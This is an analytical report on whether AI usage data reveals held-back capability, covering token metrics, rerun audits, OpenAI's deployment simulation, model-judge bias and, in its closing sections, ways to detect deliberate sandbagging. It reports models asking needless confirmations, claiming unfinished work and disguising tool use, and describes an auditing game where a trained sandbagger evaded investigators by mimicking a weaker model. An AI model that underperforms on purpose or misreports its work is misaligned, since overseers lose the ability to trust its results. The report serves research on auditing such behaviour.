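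METR's test conditions also differ from real use. Its tasks are self-contained, software can check most of the results, and a failure harms nobody. A developer handing over a real project may reasonably want better than even odds of success. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, even after METR more than doubled its stock of tasks lasting eight hours or longer. METR timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

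People who give Claude short jobs may have good reasons. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Many jobs are also short anyway, and 45 seconds may be enough to rename a variable.

### Approving and interrupting

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

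Everyone in the data passed through their first 50 sessions, but only very heavy users reached 750. The accounts all date from after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so part of the change may be people finding the setting that turns this off.

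After 750 sessions, users still approve actions by hand in more than half of sessions. A developer working on a live customer database has good reason to check each command, so manual approval doesn't necessarily waste the model's ability.

### Counting reasoning tokens

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a paper aimed largely at governments, defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how people typically use them. To estimate it, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while thinking before it answers, and called the total "thinking capabilities". It compared only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all have the same access to reasoning models.

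The paper's "power user", at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user and almost three times as many per message. If both figures describe the same people, they sent a little over twice as many messages as the median user.

This gap is between two groups of users, and OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't measure the most its tools can do. There would be some gap even if ChatGPT gave everybody all the help they could use. Someone who asks about tax law all day will use more reasoning tokens than someone who wants two recipes a week, but the second person isn't necessarily missing anything. OpenAI considers its estimate conservative and points out that its own employees average 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber, but people who build AI systems also have unusual questions.

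The number of thinking tokens also depends on the model. If OpenAI released a model that reached the same answers with half as many, everyone's "thinking capabilities" would halve, but nobody would be worse off. In the robotics experiment described earlier, the model that used the most thinking tokens improved its score less than a model that used far fewer.

OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that people in the leading ones used three times as many reasoning tokens as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. A $20 monthly subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries and probably attracts only the keenest users there, so these averages don't show that the typical Pakistani uses AI more deeply than the typical Dane. OpenAI mentions this bias.

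The paper also reports that 19% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users have never tried its data analysis tool. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that these people may have no data to analyse. The article also criticises OpenAI for treating more reasoning as more productivity, and for not mentioning that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI. The paper also offers governments a range of OpenAI programmes, from AI in schools to disaster planning. OpenAI's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that heavier users get better results, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. Anthropic has a similar interest.

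### Whether more tokens mean more benefit

In the same month, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined the overhang differently, as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them. It repeated the sevenfold figure and stated that power users can produce more economically valuable work as a result. The figure supports that claim only if value rises with tokens.

OpenAI has since applied the same approach to companies. *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, the first edition of its business series, found that firms at the 95th percentile generated 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, and that the number of messages explained only 36% of that gap. A later edition, *Enterprise signals*, reports that the gap grew from 2.6 times in January 2026 to 8.3 times in June. The 8.3 is not comparable with the earlier 3.5 because the later edition compares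 the top tenth of firms with the middle tenth and counts tokens per active user.

OpenAI re-ranks firms each month by the tokens they generate, so the "frontier" firms are ahead on tokens by definition. Their growing lead also partly reflects the spread of agents. Codex produced 64% of these customers' tokens in June, and OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) notes that agents typically generate more output because their tasks are longer. A firm could therefore reach the frontier by giving its engineers Codex, whether or not they got more done. OpenAI concedes that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, since a short response can be very valuable and a long one may add little.

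A companion paper, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), linked ChatGPT Enterprise records to the financial accounts of American public companies. In simpler comparisons, the companies that used ChatGPT most heavily tended to have higher revenue per employee. Once the researchers added further controls, revenue per employee had no meaningful association with tokens per employee.

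Forlini (2026) highlighted this result in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* and concluded that nobody yet knows whether AI helps companies make more money. The conclusion is fair, but the result is not evidence either way, because the revenue figures come from before the companies adopted ChatGPT. They can show which companies use AI heavily but not what those companies gain from it. The estimates are also imprecise, and OpenAI paid two of the five authors as contractors.

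Anthropic compared token use with wages in its June 2026 Economic Index. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens. A useful answer can be one sentence long, such as a warning that two drugs are dangerous together. Wages are only a rough guide to the value of an answer, but examples like this suggest that token counts are a poor guide to how much users benefit.

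### Whether people learn to get more from a model

Success rates measure benefit more directly than token counts do. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a higher share of successful conversations than newer users. The sample covered one week in February, and Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The raw difference was about 5 percentage points. It fell to about 3 when Anthropic compared conversations within the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, and was about 4 when it also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the use was for work.

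Some of the raw gap reflects differences in what people ask for, but most of it remains when they ask for similar things. One explanation is that people get better with practice at drawing out what the model can do. Another is that early adopters may have been more technical to begin with (a cohort effect). A third is that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the data (survivorship).

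Survivorship alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 100 new users bring the same kinds of task to Claude, and half of them succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. Six months later, 45 of the more successful users still use Claude, but only 20 of the others do. The average among those who remain is about 74%, although nobody has improved.

The judge may also favour experienced users. Someone who states a clear goal and confirms when Claude has met it makes success easier to recognise, even if the answer is no better.

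Anthropic expects to separate these explanations as it collects more data. It could first check whether people who stayed for six months were already succeeding more often in their first week than people who left. If so, survivorship explains part of the gap. To test for a cohort effect, it could compare the success rates of people who joined at different times, measured after the same number of weeks using Claude. The best evidence of learning would be the same people succeeding more often at similar tasks on the same model. The model has to stay the same because a newer one could raise success rates even if nobody learned anything.

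### What expertise contributes

Knowledge of the subject has a stronger link with success in Claude Code. For its June 2026 study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task on five levels, from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. It didn't measure coding skill, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts had to follow.

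Anthropic's strictest measure was verified success, which it counted only when Claude judged that the session had succeeded and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons are between sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month. The gap by occupation was smaller, with verified success in about 30% of sessions for people in software jobs and about 26% for everyone else.

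Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference is due to other factors, such as the kind of work and the model used. After adjusting for those, Anthropic found that each step up in expertise was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

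Part of the link between expertise and success may come from the rating method. Claude rated both from the same transcript, and a session full of misunderstandings could both make the user look like a novice and make failure more likely. Anthropic could check this by having Claude rate expertise from the first prompt alone, before anything has gone wrong.

What the experts added matters more for finding held-back capability. The accountant's reconciliation rules were new information, so success that depended on them isn't evidence of holding back. But if an expert succeeds by telling Claude to run the tests before finishing, a novice's session could have gone better without any new information from the user, because Claude could have run the tests unprompted. An analyst could label experts' instructions as either new facts or directions about how to work, then add only the directions to novices'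 requests to see how much of the gap better default behaviour could close.

### Separating the possible causes

The same low level of use could come from a user who doesn't know how to ask, a user who is sensibly cautious, a product whose default settings limit the model, or a model that does less than it can unless the user pushes it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one week in June 2026, 67.4% of Codex users in outside organisations never ran two tasks at the same time, compared with 10.7% of users at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues argue that people with the same model would use it in similar ways if only its capability mattered, so context must matter too.

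That is a sound argument, but "context" could mean many things. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, plenty of training and colleagues who build the product, and they also do different work. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of all tokens rose from roughly 20% to 75% within about a month in spring 2026. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time and the tools were improving, so the rise doesn't show which mattered more.

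People's requests have also become much more ambitious. Johnston and colleagues estimate that in December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one task that would take a person eight hours, and that 25.6% did in May 2026. The models improved in between, so December's users may not have left all that capability unused. Giving a sample of May's requests to December's model would show how many it could already have done.

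Defaults matter in some cases. Most people left Claude Code on medium effort after Anthropic lowered the default to that level. In the June 2026 Economic Index, Claude rated its own autonomy 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, even when all three used Sonnet, a mid-range model. But this may be because people choose Claude Code for the jobs they want to hand over completely.

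Held-back capability is harder to recognise when a model stops to ask, because asking is often the right thing to do. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude examined 500,000 completed turns to see why it had stopped, it attributed 35% of the stops to offering a choice between approaches, 12% to missing passwords or access, and 11% to seeking approval before acting. Claude can do little without a password it needs, but a request for approval could be good judgment, a rule of the product, or a habit from training, since Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous.

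The user's next message helps show whether Claude needed to ask a question. If people nearly always answer a certain question with "yes, go ahead", Claude could probably have continued without asking. But if the action can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, asking every time may be justified even if only one answer in a hundred is "no".

Randomised experiments would give stronger evidence about each cause:

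| Possible cause | What the provider could change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Teach a random half of new users how to direct the agent | They complete more of the same kinds of task |
| Caution | Give a random half of users a reliable way to undo the agent's actions | They hand over longer jobs |
| Product defaults | Give new accounts different default settings at random | Their results differ, although anyone could have changed the settings |
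| A model that waits | Tell the model to continue without asking on a random half of tasks that are safe to automate | It completes more of them correctly with no new facts |

Each experiment should measure completed work, for example by whether the code passes its tests a week later. Longer turns and higher token counts would not be enough, because a stuck agent also runs for a long time and produces a lot of text.

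## Rerunning real requests to test whether the model could have done better

Complaints, abandoned sessions and shorter thinking can be signs that a model held back. To test this, an analyst cuts off the conversation right after the request and has the same model write new replies under different conditions.

### Four sets of new replies

The analyst generates several new replies under each of four conditions:

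| New replies written with | Compared with | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| The original settings | The logged reply | Luck |
| More reasoning | New replies at the original settings | Effort |
| The logged reply and a bare request to improve it | New replies at the original settings | Prompting |
| The logged reply and the user's later correction | Replies to the bare request to improve | Missing information |

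Suppose someone asks a model to scale a recipe from four people to ten, and the reply leaves the number of eggs unchanged. If new replies at the original settings nearly always get the eggs right, the user was unlucky. If only half of them do, but nearly all do with more reasoning, the model was probably reasoning too little. If asking the model to improve its reply, without naming the mistake, is enough to fix the eggs, the model could find the mistake when prompted to check its work. But if the user's complaint was that the dish won't fit in a small oven, the original request didn't include that information, and only replies written with the complaint in view are likely to suggest baking in two batches.

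The analyst probably chose the request because the logged reply was bad, so the test for effort compares new replies only with other new replies.

The result of simply asking the model to improve its answer is harder to interpret. The model gets a second chance to think, so some of any gain comes from the extra thinking. It also starts from a draft that the analyst picked for being bad, and it may repeat the mistake. To find out how much the model normally gains from checking its own work, the analyst can have it write a fresh draft and then revise that.

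A user's correction tells the model that its reply was wrong and may also supply new facts. A fifth set of replies, in which the user writes only "that's wrong", would separate the two effects. Some corrections add no new facts, such as "You forgot the eggs" when the original request mentioned eggs. If the reply improves after such a correction, the model may well have been holding back. The analyst should therefore sort corrections by whether the model already had the information.

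The reruns must use the model that wrote the logged reply. In the user-feedback study described earlier, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer old LMSYS-Chat-1M requests from scratch. A scoring model rated the new answer higher in 86% of cases where the original had drawn a complaint, and in 88% of cases picked at random. Because the two rates were so similar, the improvement probably came from replacing older, weaker models. A provider that wants to run this test later must keep its old models, along with the system prompts, tools and settings they used.

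### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The closest large-scale use of reruns is a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took people's conversations with the previous model and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.4, for example, answered requests that people had sent to GPT-5.2. Model judges labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of tools. After the release, the same judges labelled the new model's replies to real users, so the researchers could check their forecasts.

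OpenAI used this method to measure misbehaviour. The company considers it general enough to simulate "any deployment-time model property", but using it to find held-back capability would require two changes. First, the search would have to keep the same model and change its conditions, whereas OpenAI changed the model and tried to keep its conditions the same. Second, the judge would have to decide how good a reply is, which is usually harder than recognising a forbidden one.

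Two of the 20 categories come close to measuring help that users didn't get. In "confirmation hacking", the model asks for needless confirmation or clarification when it could do the task. Williams and colleagues forecast 22.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 17.6, down from 45.0 for GPT-5.2. In the other category, the model claims to have finished work it hasn't done. They forecast 281.2 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 259.1.

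The data covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats and conversations from OpenAI staff, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API. They also excluded conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. The sample therefore omits some requests where extra effort may help a lot, such as finding what is wrong with a messy spreadsheet the user has uploaded.

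### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the 13 (54%). Across all 20 categories and three releases, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

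That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a rough forecast will put them in nearly the right order. Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that the simulation would be more accurate for GPT-5.4 than a much simpler forecast, which assumed no change from GPT-5.2. The results didn't support this. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. It did better where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories.

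The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. However, Williams and colleagues found that a simulation would have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

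To find the source of the error, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rerun requests from its own real conversations. Because the model and the requests were now the same, any remaining difference in rates had to come from chance or from how they ran the model. How they ran it explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real service, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, which they have since corrected.

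An audit for held-back capability needs the same check first. The analyst should rerun a random sample of requests at the original settings and see whether the new replies are as good on average as the logged ones. They should be, because good and bad luck should cancel out in a random sample. If the new replies are worse, the rerun may be missing a tool or part of the system prompt, and the analyst could mistake the drop in quality for a change in effort.

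The rate of the typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to system prompts may have contributed. An analyst should therefore run every condition on the same requests, rather than compare high-effort replies from one week with medium-effort replies from another.

### Whether models recognise a rerun

A rerun would be misleading if the model could tell it was being tested and behaved differently. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real or a test. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. For standard tests, including competition mathematics and coding benchmarks, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified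 came largely from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

However, these figures apply to reruns that leave the conversation unchanged, and a request to improve the last reply adds a new message. That message may not stand out, since users often write similar ones, but the analyst can check by running the altered conversations through the same classifier.

### Agents and longer conversations

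An agent's work depends on things outside the conversation, such as files that have since changed. The analyst also can't safely rerun the work on live systems, where the agent might delete something. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff, using a judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulation, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the simulating model the tool results from the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

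Imitating tool responses would be harder in an audit of effort, because an agent that works harder may open files that the original session never touched, and the results recorded in that session would then be little help. A copy of the code solves this for ordinary files, but not for a web page that has since changed.

Williams and colleagues also simulated only one reply per conversation, because simulating several hadn't noticeably improved their forecasts in early experiments. One reply may be too few to measure lost help. With more reasoning, a model might realise that it needs to ask a question, and the rerun would end before the model could use the answer. The analyst could have a second model play the user, as Laban and colleagues did, and let it reveal only facts the real user gave at some point.

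### Reruns by outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its logs, so Williams and colleagues tried their method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Their predictions of which of two models would misbehave more were correct in 63.9% of comparisons, versus 50% for guessing.

WildChat may be better for comparing two settings of one model than for forecasting rates. Both settings would get the same requests, so it matters less that people wrote them in 2023 and 2024. The average gap between the settings would still be wrong for today's users if extra reasoning helps most with work that is rare in WildChat, such as long coding jobs.

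### Revisions with and without the user's feedback

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend compared a bare request to improve a reply with the user's own feedback. They took 1,000 replies that had drawn complaints in public chat collections. Two models revised each reply, once with the user's feedback and once without it. A model judge that could see the feedback then decided whether each revision had fixed the problem.

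| Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (much smaller) | 26% | 53% |

Of the problems Gemini could fix, it could fix most without being told what the user had complained about. But other models wrote the original replies, so part of the 70% is one model correcting another's work, which doesn't show that the original model had a better answer available. The experiment also included no fresh replies at the original settings, so it can't show how often the original models failed by chance.

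The 70% also applies only to feedback that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. Before the experiment, a model sorted the feedback and judged that 47.9% of it was of this kind. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of the model's decisions. The experiment left out the remaining feedback, which was personal or subjective, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions that it should be vegan. If Gemini couldn't have anticipated any of that feedback, it could fix about 34% of all complaints unaided (0.70 × 0.479).

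The judge is a bigger weakness. Human annotators checked its verdicts on 63 of the real revisions, and agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the annotators and the judge each marked 80% of revisions as fixed, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 76%. The judge would then catch only about 39% of the revisions the annotators marked as failed, so the true rates could be well below the published ones.

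For a firmer test, the researchers deliberately spoiled good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. The annotators and the judge agreed much more in this test, with a kappa of 0.81. Gemini fixed 86.3% of the spoiled answers without feedback and 95.6% with it. Qwen fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it according to the paper's text, but 49.2% and 80.8% according to its tables.

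With the spoiled answers, roughly a third of the benefit of detailed feedback came from learning that there was an error somewhere, which gave the models a reason to look again but no facts about the task. Feedback that explained how to fix the error raised Gemini's success rate by 9.3 percentage points and Qwen's by 31.6. Feedback that said only that the answer was wrong raised them by 3.4 and 10.3 points. The one-third share is approximate because the researchers tried the vaguer feedback on fewer examples.

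### Judges that prefer the unfixed reply

An analyst running these comparisons also has to decide what to show the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, choose between the two revisions without showing it the feedback. In real conversations where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% when Qwen had. In most of the other cases, it preferred the revision that still had the problem.

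The judge that decided which replies were fixed had a kappa of 0.24, so some of the replies it marked as unfixed may have been better. The spoiled answers are stronger evidence. For those, the judge chose the corrected reply in about 81% of cases for Qwen but only 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, the more capable model.

One likely reason is that revisions made without feedback more often changed the tone or formatting, and the judge seems to have rewarded these stylistic changes. Another is that judges miss the same errors as the models they judge. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions of spoiled answers, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error unaided, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback itself. This is a problem for an audit because the judge is weakest on the flaws that the model was least likely to notice.

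Don-Yehiya and colleagues think judge bias also explains why Liu and colleagues found so little benefit from users' complaints, though it is probably only part of the explanation. A judge that isn't told about a user's personal preference has no basis for favouring the reply that satisfies it, and by Don-Yehiya and colleagues' own count, about half of feedback expresses such preferences. But if a user points out a factual error, a good judge should prefer the corrected answer even without seeing the complaint.

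The judge can use the user's correction to grade the replies. The analyst shows the correction to the judge for every set of replies, but shows it to the model only in the condition that tests for missing information. "Does this recipe scale the eggs?" is easier for the judge to answer than "Which recipe is better?", and a reply's polish has less influence on the answer.

Adding judges helps less when they share biases. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) calculates that twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. Showing each pair of replies in both orders cancels a preference for the reply shown first, but not a preference for the longer one.

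### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a provider draws 20,000 requests at random from users who have agreed to such research. A model judge marks 3% of the logged replies, or 600, as falling short of what the user asked for. To check the judge, people label a separate sample. They find that it catches 80% of real shortfalls (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of good replies (its specificity), so it wrongly marks the other 2%. The correction applied earlier to needless refusals then gives a true rate of (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same correction for model judges in general. Uncorrected rates tend to be too high for rare events and too low for common ones. With this judge, the uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true rate is below about 9%.

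About 256 of the 20,000 replies fell short. The judge marked 205 of them, along with 395 replies that were fine.

The estimate is very sensitive to the judge's specificity. At 99%, the corrected rate would be 2.5%, and at 97% it would be zero. If people measured the specificity on 500 good replies, the 95% interval for the corrected rate would run from zero to nearly 3%, according to Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Narrowing it to half a percentage point either side would require more than 7,000 labelled good replies. Labelling more bad replies would hardly help, because almost all of the uncertainty is about how often the judge wrongly marks good replies as bad.

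Next, people read the 600 marked conversations and confirm the 205 real shortfalls. In 80 of these, the user later wrote a correction. The provider generates ten new replies per request under each condition and gets these success rates:

| Condition | All 205 requests | The 80 with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 45% | 35% |
| More reasoning | 60% | 45% |
| Bare request to improve | 58% | 50% |
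| User's correction | (not possible) | 80% |

Every logged reply to these requests was a failure, yet the model succeeds in 45% of new attempts at the original settings, so luck played a large part. More reasoning raises the success rate by 15 points, which is the estimate of held-back capability on these requests. If the gain varies between requests with a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. Giving the model the user's correction raises the success rate by 30 points over only asking it to improve. Much of that gain probably comes from information the original request lacked, though the analyst should check how many corrections only pointed to something the user had already written.

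A 15-point gain on 1.3% of requests improves about 0.2% of all requests. That might still be worth having, but more reasoning could also spoil replies that would have been good. If it turned 0.3% of good replies into bad ones, switching it on for everyone would do more harm than good. To check for this, the provider has to generate new replies at both settings for a random sample of all requests, not just the ones that went wrong.

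### When the judge treats the conditions differently

The audit produces almost 7,000 new replies, so a model judge will have to grade most of them. The judge's error rates may differ between conditions, because more reasoning can make a wrong answer look more thorough.

Suppose the model is right 70% of the time whether or not it thinks for longer. The judge accepts 90% of right answers in both cases, but it accepts 20% of the wrong answers written at the original settings and 40% of those written with more reasoning. The raw scores will be 69% and 75%, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases. If the analyst corrects both scores using error rates measured at the original settings, they become 70% and 79%, and the false gap grows from six points to nearly nine.

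*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one correction between two models can make the better one appear worse. This happened with biology questions from a standard benchmark. One judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

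The remedy is to have people label a sample of replies from each condition, then correct each condition's score using the judge's error rates in that condition. If the judge is close to guessing in any condition, its scores there can't be corrected, and people should grade those replies themselves.

### Picking the best of several

An analyst who generates eight replies with more reasoning and reports the highest-scoring one will probably find an improvement even if there isn't one. Suppose all eight replies are equally good and the judge's scores differ only by chance. Arbuzov gives the average overstatement as

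overstatement = *σ* · *m*ₙ

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the judge's noise and *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. If the judge's scores on a ten-point scale have a noise of one point, eight replies that all deserve a 6 will produce a winner with a score of about 7.4.

When the replies do differ in quality, the top-scoring reply is more likely to be a good one, and its score is overstated by less. If half of the variation in scores reflects real quality, the overstatement for eight replies falls to about 1.0 standard deviation of the noise. This error differs from counting a model's one lucky success in ten attempts, because the model did solve the problem in that one attempt, while the top-scoring reply may be no better than the rest.

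The same thing happens when an analyst tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the one that scores best. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping each rewrite that scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than the models' accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, they were 1 to 5 points higher. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% of the proposed rewrites were real improvements, depending on the task and model.

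Hu and Tang correct the overstatement by scoring both the starting and final instructions on fresh questions. With 64 fresh questions, the overstatement disappeared on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The provider in the invented audit could use 100 of its 205 requests to choose the best prompt and measure the gap on the other 105. This would widen the margin of error from about 5 points to about 7.

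To test selection itself, as Chai did, the analyst should have one judge pick the winner, then have people or a judge with different biases score it without seeing the original scores.

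## Whether usage data can reveal deliberate underperformance

A rerun can show that a model was able to give a better answer, but not whether it gave the worse one on purpose. No company or outside reviewer appears to have published a confirmed case of a model sandbagging in ordinary use. To confirm one, an analyst would need to show that the shortfall depends on what the model stands to gain rather than on how hard the work is. For example, a model trying to avoid tighter controls might do badly at research on controlling AI models and well at everything else.

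### Signs of intent and their innocent explanations

Suppose a new model completes 85% of ordinary bug fixes but only 70% of equally difficult ones in code for safety research. Safety code may use unusual tools, or training may have covered it less. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, states that the company's reinforcement learning includes varied coding tasks but doesn't directly target safety work. An older model can serve as a control, because unusual tools would hold it back too:

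excess gap = (ordinary − sensitive, new model) − (ordinary − sensitive, old model)

If the older model completes 75% of the ordinary tasks and 68% of the sensitive ones, the excess gap is 15 − 7 = 8 points. With 200 sensitive tasks per model and plenty of ordinary ones, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the result could be due to chance. The analyst would need about 520 sensitive tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. Even a real gap might only mean that the new model's training improved ordinary coding more than sensitive work. Anthropic found, in a looser comparison using test tasks, that its models improved on safety-related work in much the same pattern as on other work, which it treats as weak reassurance.

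The model might instead underperform for one type of user. An analyst could test this by rerunning a coding request after changing only the user's stated employer, from an AI regulator to a bakery. If the code written for the regulator has more bugs, that is suspicious, but the model may just have learned to write different kinds of code for different readers.

Another test is to train the model lightly, for instance on a single worked example. One example contains too little information to teach a difficult skill, so a model that improves greatly afterward probably had the skill already. This doesn't prove that the model underperformed deliberately, because the example may have taught it the expected format or broken a habit of giving up early.

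The most direct evidence would be a stated plan in the model's reasoning to do badly in order to avoid some consequence. The analyst also has to check what the user asked for, because a model acting as a tutor may withhold an answer so that a student can work it out, and a programming teacher may ask for code with deliberate mistakes.

If a model's written reasoning never mentions deliberate underperformance, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't doing it. Anthropic thinks low-level sandbagging is simple enough to do without written reasoning. A technical error also exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward system in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which may have taught the model to make that reasoning look acceptable.

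Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to detect faked memory loss. Someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, applied this idea to three small models instructed to underperform. None had scored significantly below chance in a pilot study. However, one model, Llama-3-8B, chose the fifth of ten options about half the time, even after Cacioli shuffled the answers. The other two barely followed the instruction. Nobody knows how often a model that isn't deliberately underperforming would show the same pattern, and most real requests aren't multiple-choice.

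### The auditing games

In December 2025 Taylor and colleagues tested whether investigators could tell which models were sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform unless the prompt contained a trigger, and gave some of the models harmless quirks. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In a second phase it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

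| Model | What it really was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many kinds of task | Innocent | Sandbagger |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only; overused double negatives | Sandbagger | Innocent |
| Baobab | Innocent; overused double negatives | Sandbagger | Sandbagger |
| Maple | Innocent; sometimes switched languages | Sandbagger | Innocent |
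| Yew | Innocent; a small model padded to look larger | Sandbagger | Sandbagger |

The blue team got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second. Cedar had learned to imitate a model that really was weaker. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers and declared it the only model fit for release.

The false alarms are just as relevant to anyone reading logs. An AI tool flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on science questions as suspiciously close to half. Yew was a copy of the small model that the team used as its trusted reference. It kept repeating commands that had already failed, which looked deliberate to people who assumed it was a large model that would avoid such mistakes. An analyst who overestimates a model could easily mistake its ordinary failures for sandbagging.

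Better prompts didn't separate the sandbaggers from the innocent models either, because some innocent models improved as much or more, even after the team added irrelevant text such as Bible verses. A detector that looked for dishonesty in the models' internal activity correctly picked out Cedar, but it also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

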